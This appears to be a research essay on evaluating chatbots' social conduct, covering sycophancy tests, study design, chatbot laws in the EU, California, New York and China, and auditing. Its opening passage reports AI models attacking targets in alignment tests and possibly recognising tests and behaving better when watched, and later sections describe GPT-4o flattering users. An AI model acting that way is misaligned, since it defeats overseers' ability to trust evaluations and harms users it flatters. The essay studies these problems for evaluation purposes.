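Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that this happened in their scenarios. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also considered this possibility much more often. Their lower attack rate could reflect a real improvement or just a better ability to spot tests.

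Recognising that an environment is artificial can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would with real people, because it may treat harm to an invented person as harmless. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it still attacked in 32%. It might behave better with real targets. But the incidents that Anthropic reviewed are a reason for caution about excusing attacks on these grounds. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation but was connected to real systems by mistake.

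Researchers mostly detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, so they miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took precautions, such as checking whether the simulated users had leaked their instructions, but they couldn't establish how often the models recognised the test.

The problem affects some kinds of evidence much more than others. Knowing that a question is a test doesn't help a model that can't work out where Sally will look. Tests of conduct are more affected, because a model is usually able to behave well and may do so only when it is being tested. The problem least affects records of ordinary conversations, such as those in which Anthropic measured sycophancy, and trials in which people bring their own problems.

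### A study that would test the link

None of these studies compares models' scores for theory of mind, emotion capability, cultural competence or moral reasoning with how people fare after using the models. Slightly more evidence links scores to models' conduct, most of it from Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that one kind of training in moral advice improved conduct in other tests. That is far from showing that the highest-scoring model will treat people best.

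A direct study would recruit people who have a real quarrel with a relative or friend and randomly assign each person to one of many models. Beforehand, the researchers would record every model's scores on social tests and in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A month later they would ask both sides of the quarrel, with their consent, whether they had spoken and how they felt about it. Asking only the user would favour models that flatter. People at risk of violence would need help from a human instead, and the researchers shouldn't count renewed contact as a success where distance was better.

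The study would need a lot of models, since each one contributes a single point to the correlation. Suppose that quarrels ease for about half of all users and that this share varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 400 people per model, chance adds another 2.5 points, so 80% of the measured variance is real (25 ÷ 31.25). If the true correlation between social scores and outcomes is 0.6, the researchers can expect to observe 0.6 × √0.8, or about 0.54. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need roughly

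n = (2.8 ÷ arctanh r)² + 3

models, which comes to 25 when r is 0.54. That makes 10,000 participants, about as many as took part in the manipulation experiments, although a month of follow-up would cost far more than a single session.

The researchers should then check whether the result holds among models with similar general scores. Two judges could also rate the transcripts without knowing which model wrote them, to show whether any benefit came from better conduct, such as asking what the argument was about.

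Test scores and users' outcomes could still be correlated because some developers do everything more carefully. A developer could avoid this problem by training two copies of one model to the same score on the social test, the first on questions like those in the test and the second on good advice about other problems. It would then assign new participants to one of the copies or to the original model. If only the second copy's users fared better than the original's, the experiment would show that models with the same score can affect users differently, depending on how they were trained.

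## What laws and release decisions need, and what evidence they get

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer has to judge whether it will treat people acceptably, and several governments now regulate how chatbots treat people. Their rules deal with conduct, such as flattering a child, and with effects on users, such as emotional dependence, but hardly mention abilities such as theory of mind.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty | What someone has to measure | Nearest existing test |
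|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation | In force since February 2025 | No manipulation that distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Changed decisions and the resulting harm | Experiments that compare people with and without the chatbot |
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition | In force since February 2025 | No inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Whether the system infers emotions at all | Inspection of the product |
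| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | Power to persuade and deceive on a large scale | The same experiments, on a small scale |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A protocol for talk of suicide | How well the chatbot detects suicidal thoughts | Conversations graded by clinicians |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 2027 | Reasonable measures against flattering children excessively or encouraging emotional reliance | How often the chatbot does this | Simulated conversations |
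| New York S. 9051-B | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | No flattery of minors or claims to a relationship with them | Whether the chatbot ever does this | Simulated conversations |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | No inducing emotional dependence, at any age | Users' dependence over time | Questionnaires in trials lasting weeks |

None of these rules names a test that a developer has to pass.

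### Manipulation and emotion in EU law

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies when four things are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation offer evidence on the first and third points, but an experiment measures the average effect on a group. If the daughter broke with her mother after a chatbot encouraged her to, nobody could tell from that average whether she would have done it anyway. Harm is even harder to study, because researchers can't ethically let participants make decisions that hurt them badly.

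The ban on emotion recognition applies however accurate a system is, so enforcing it requires no test of skill. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. A school's chatbot may therefore infer from a pupil's typed messages that she is upset, but a system that infers this from her tone of voice probably breaks the law. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the ground that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, an argument also made in the dispute over emotion tests.

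The Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. Taking one user's side in a family quarrel would fall well outside that definition.

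### Flattering a child in New York and California

New York's governor signed the strictest of the American laws on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 kinds of feature for users under 18, including producing outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy". The law covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, and fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

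The ban has no threshold. A feature counts as unsafe if it produces such an output "at any point" in an interaction, so a developer would need to show that its model practically never flatters. Suppose a model flatters the user in one reply out of 1,000. The chance that it does so at least once in a conversation with 20 replies is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

or 20,000 conversations in every million. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 replies in a row without any flattery. That is cheap to arrange with simulated users, but someone still has to decide what flattery is. The outside experts who reviewed conversations for ImpactBench often disagreed about such things, and telling a nervous 14-year-old that her draft is good may be flattery or ordinary encouragement. The attorney general can write rules that settle some of these questions.

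Several other parts of the law conflict with what emotion tests reward. New York prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor asked. It also prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's own emotional appeals, and the use of personal information that the minor gave more than 12 hours earlier. The FACET test of written replies gives credit for drawing out a user's feelings. If the daughter were 15 and lived in New York, the model could ask what the argument was about, but asking how she felt about it might be illegal, and so might using what she had said about it the next day. Training a model to score well on FACET could therefore make it more likely to break the law in conversations with teenagers.

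California's new law, signed by the governor on 10 September, allows more judgement. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct with children (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). These include praise or flattery that is excessive for the context, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. A developer could meet this standard with a low rate of flattery instead of none, though the law doesn't specify a rate.

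Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must also write a risk assessment that summarises the results of any evaluations of the harms the law covers and cites the public benchmarks the operator consulted. An operator that relied on public benchmarks alone must explain why. This is sensible because developers can easily train on public questions. But the harms include "severe" psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child", and a benchmark that counts flattering replies can't measure how severe the harm to a child was.

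Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law and that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law itself is less strict, because when the threat is credible and imminent, an operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

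SB 1119 also deletes the child-specific duties in California's earlier law, SB 243, including reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. If the deletion takes effect on the usual date, neither set of duties will apply in the first half of 2027.

### Detecting talk of suicide

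The remaining duties in SB 243 apply to users of every age. An operator must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, must report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. The law calls for "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", as quoted in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*. It doesn't define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, so developers have to decide which remarks should trigger a response.

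New York has had a similar duty since November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companion chatbots to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits this duty to systems that remember users, ask them unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, so a general assistant that lacks any one of these features is exempt.

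The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether detection works. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations involve suicidal thoughts. One chatbot detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. Another detects only half and raises false alarms in 2%. If each flagged conversation leads to one referral, the second chatbot makes nearly twice as many referrals as the first, even though it detects fewer of the conversations that involve suicidal thoughts.

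| | Real cases found | False alarms | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detector | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Worse detector | 500 | 19,980 | 20,480 |

The worse chatbot has almost twice as many reported referrals and misses five times as many people. False alarms do little harm when the user only sees a hotline number, but they matter more when a parent gets a message. To compare the two chatbots, a regulator would need conversations that clinicians had already graded. FACET includes a task of this kind, and models' scores on it varied widely, so such a test can reveal large differences between models.

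### Emotional dependence in China

China's rules go furthest in protecting adults. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. This duty comes closer than anything in the American laws to requiring emotional capability.

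A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages, how the provider identifies extreme situations, and how it handles complaints. It doesn't have to measure dependence. Time spent isn't an established substitute, since the trial by OpenAI and MIT couldn't show whether heavy use causes dependence. Measuring dependence properly would mean asking the same users about it repeatedly and comparing them with people who used a different version of the service.

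The rules cover services that simulate a person and sustain an emotional interaction. They exclude knowledge questions and work assistants, so whether they cover a general chatbot that people also confide in depends on how officials classify it. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the definitions need improvement. They propose a system of risk testing before release and want regulators to consider users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs protection. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if a violation endangers life and health and causes harm, although officials can also shut the service down.

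The Chinese rules also require providers to respect "social morality and ethics". A moral test for this purpose would need a state-approved answer key, so the state would decide which answers are correct even where people disagree. None of the rules in the table requires a chatbot to adapt to a user's culture.

### What common benchmarks contribute

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the usual benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU Code. It used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify 194,955 questions by which of these each one tests. The questions came from six benchmarks. Five of them, including MMLU and the bias test BBQ, appear regularly in developers' reports, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

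The researchers calculated each category's share of the questions in each of the six benchmarks, then averaged those shares so that the largest benchmark wouldn't dominate. A question could fall into several categories.

| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
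| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |

Nearly half of the 642 questions on manipulation come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One of its tasks is a set of 250 logic puzzles about who is lying, which may account for most of these questions. Solving such puzzles has little to do with manipulating someone. The questions on misalignment are mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

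Prandi and colleagues nevertheless report that the benchmarks cover 88.2% of the risk of harmful manipulation. They added up five categories they considered relevant, including hallucination and bias. But a wrong answer to a history question isn't manipulation, and neither is the stereotyping that BBQ tests for. The 642 questions about manipulation make up 0.3% of the total. The sum also counts some questions more than once.

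The labels may be unreliable too. Gemini agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but at these rates only two or three of those questions would have been about manipulation. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of an academic exam, and it gave exactly the same number the label for hallucination. The raw totals also include questions on which developers don't score their models. Nearly 100,000 of the 115,700 questions from MMLU are practice material supplied with the benchmark.

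These faults probably didn't cause the study to miss many questions on manipulation, but its choice of benchmarks might have, because it left out dedicated tests of persuasion. The study shows that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements by reporting its usual scores. Prandi and colleagues claim only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own".

### What developers report

Researchers have criticized this gap for several years. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most tested the model alone, without the people using it, and that several ethical and social risks had no evaluations. An earlier review, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), had listed harms to human autonomy among the poorly covered areas. According to *Towards interactive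 evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), the tests that did run over several turns mostly assumed a malicious user, so a model that passes them may still give bad advice to someone who wants help.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models. They checked how the reports covered seven impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and moderation. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental cost had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

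Emotional dependence is not among the seven. The taxonomy the team used separates properties of a model from effects on people and society, such as changes in trust. The team excluded these effects because they depend on how a product is used. That was reasonable for a study of base models, but it means even a large audit of social impacts can miss the effects that the New York and Chinese rules are about.

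The team also interviewed developers, who gave low priority to disclosing information such as where their data came from unless disclosure helped sell the product or a law required it. If they treat emotional reliance the same way, the new laws may produce more testing than appeals from academics would.

System cards provide evidence closer to release decisions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers ran 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the companies whose models they help to evaluate. When a company designs, runs and marks a test and decides what to publish, readers can't tell whether a good result reflects the model's ability or a lenient test. Internal tests can still be good, and companies have access that outsiders lack.

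### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI says it tested the update in several ways before release. Automated evaluations of abilities such as mathematics and coding looked good, and the model went through safety checks for serious harms. In a small trial, users seemed to prefer the new version. Some expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

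OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial with users also measured whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please them.

Studying users was not enough in this case, because OpenAI asked the wrong question about them. A trial that followed people's quarrels for a month might have found the problem, but far too late for an ordinary update. A cheap test that scored a few hundred conversations for whether the model agreed when it shouldn't would probably have been more useful here than either the trial or a better theory-of-mind benchmark.

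OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and said that behavioural problems could block a launch even when the numbers looked good. In August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score in the GPT-5 system card. That October, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

### Social tests under a safety heading

The shortage of research described at the start may be partly a matter of labels. Developers test how models treat people, but they report the results under safety or alignment, so the results aren't included in counts of papers on emotion or theory of mind. Examples include OpenAI's additions, Anthropic's tests for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions, and Google's tests of harmful manipulation before the release of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

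The objection is correct about conduct. It is a mistake to conclude from Fang and colleagues' 1% that companies ignore users' emotions, and a sycophancy test is more relevant to the laws in the table than a quiz about a character's feelings.

The evidence is weaker on the abilities behind the conduct. Neither a sycophancy rate nor a trial with users shows whether the model misread the mother or flattered the daughter. Training the model to disagree more often will fix only the flattery, and may make it contradict users who are right. Tests of culture also don't clearly belong under safety, because a reply that suits an American family but offends a Korean one breaks no rule.

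Outsiders can rarely check the private tests either, and the new laws only partly change this. California's operators must document their risk assessments, but they need only publish a general description of their safety policy. The audit reports they give to the attorney general are confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary. So researchers who want to know whether a company's flattery score predicts anything about real children will still need the company's cooperation.

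### What an auditor could check now

Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

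An audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor could ask for the list of tests a model had to pass before release, confirm that staff ran them on the version the public got, and find out who could overrule a bad result. In the GPT-4o case, such an audit might have found that testers' doubts had no formal weight. It wouldn't necessarily have shown that a test was missing, because OpenAI had followed its own process. California's child-safety audits, which large operators must complete by 2029, have a similar emphasis. Auditors will report whether an operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describe the testing behind its safeguards.

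Few organisations are ready to go beyond that on social behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the specialised third-party evaluators were all in the United States and the United Kingdom. Its examples are Apollo Research, which mainly tests for deception, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and Transluce, which examines models' inner workings. Deception overlaps with manipulation, but catching a model that hides its actions from an engineer doesn't prepare anyone to judge advice about a marriage. Counsellors and child psychologists know more about such advice, but would need help with the testing.

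Outside evaluators also may not be independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the current arrangement as dependent on companies' goodwill. Outside evaluation mostly happens when a company agrees to it or pays for it, and either way the company controls the terms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists minimum conditions that evaluators themselves have proposed, which cover access to the model, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

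An auditor with adequate access could already check a figure such as Anthropic's 9% rate of sycophancy in guidance conversations. The auditor would draw 400 of those conversations at random, remove anything that identifies the user, and have two people score each one without seeing the company's labels. If they also arrived at 9%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. At five minutes per reading, the scoring would take about 67 hours. The same readers could also mark conversations in which the model misunderstood the absent person, an error the company's figure doesn't separate from flattery.

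An auditor can't yet certify that a given rate of sycophantic replies is safe, because nobody has established how much harm such a reply does on average. An auditor also can't confirm from transcripts alone that a company is complying with a ban on inducing dependence. That would take repeated contact with users, so a company hoping to pass such an audit in 2027 would have to start collecting the data now.
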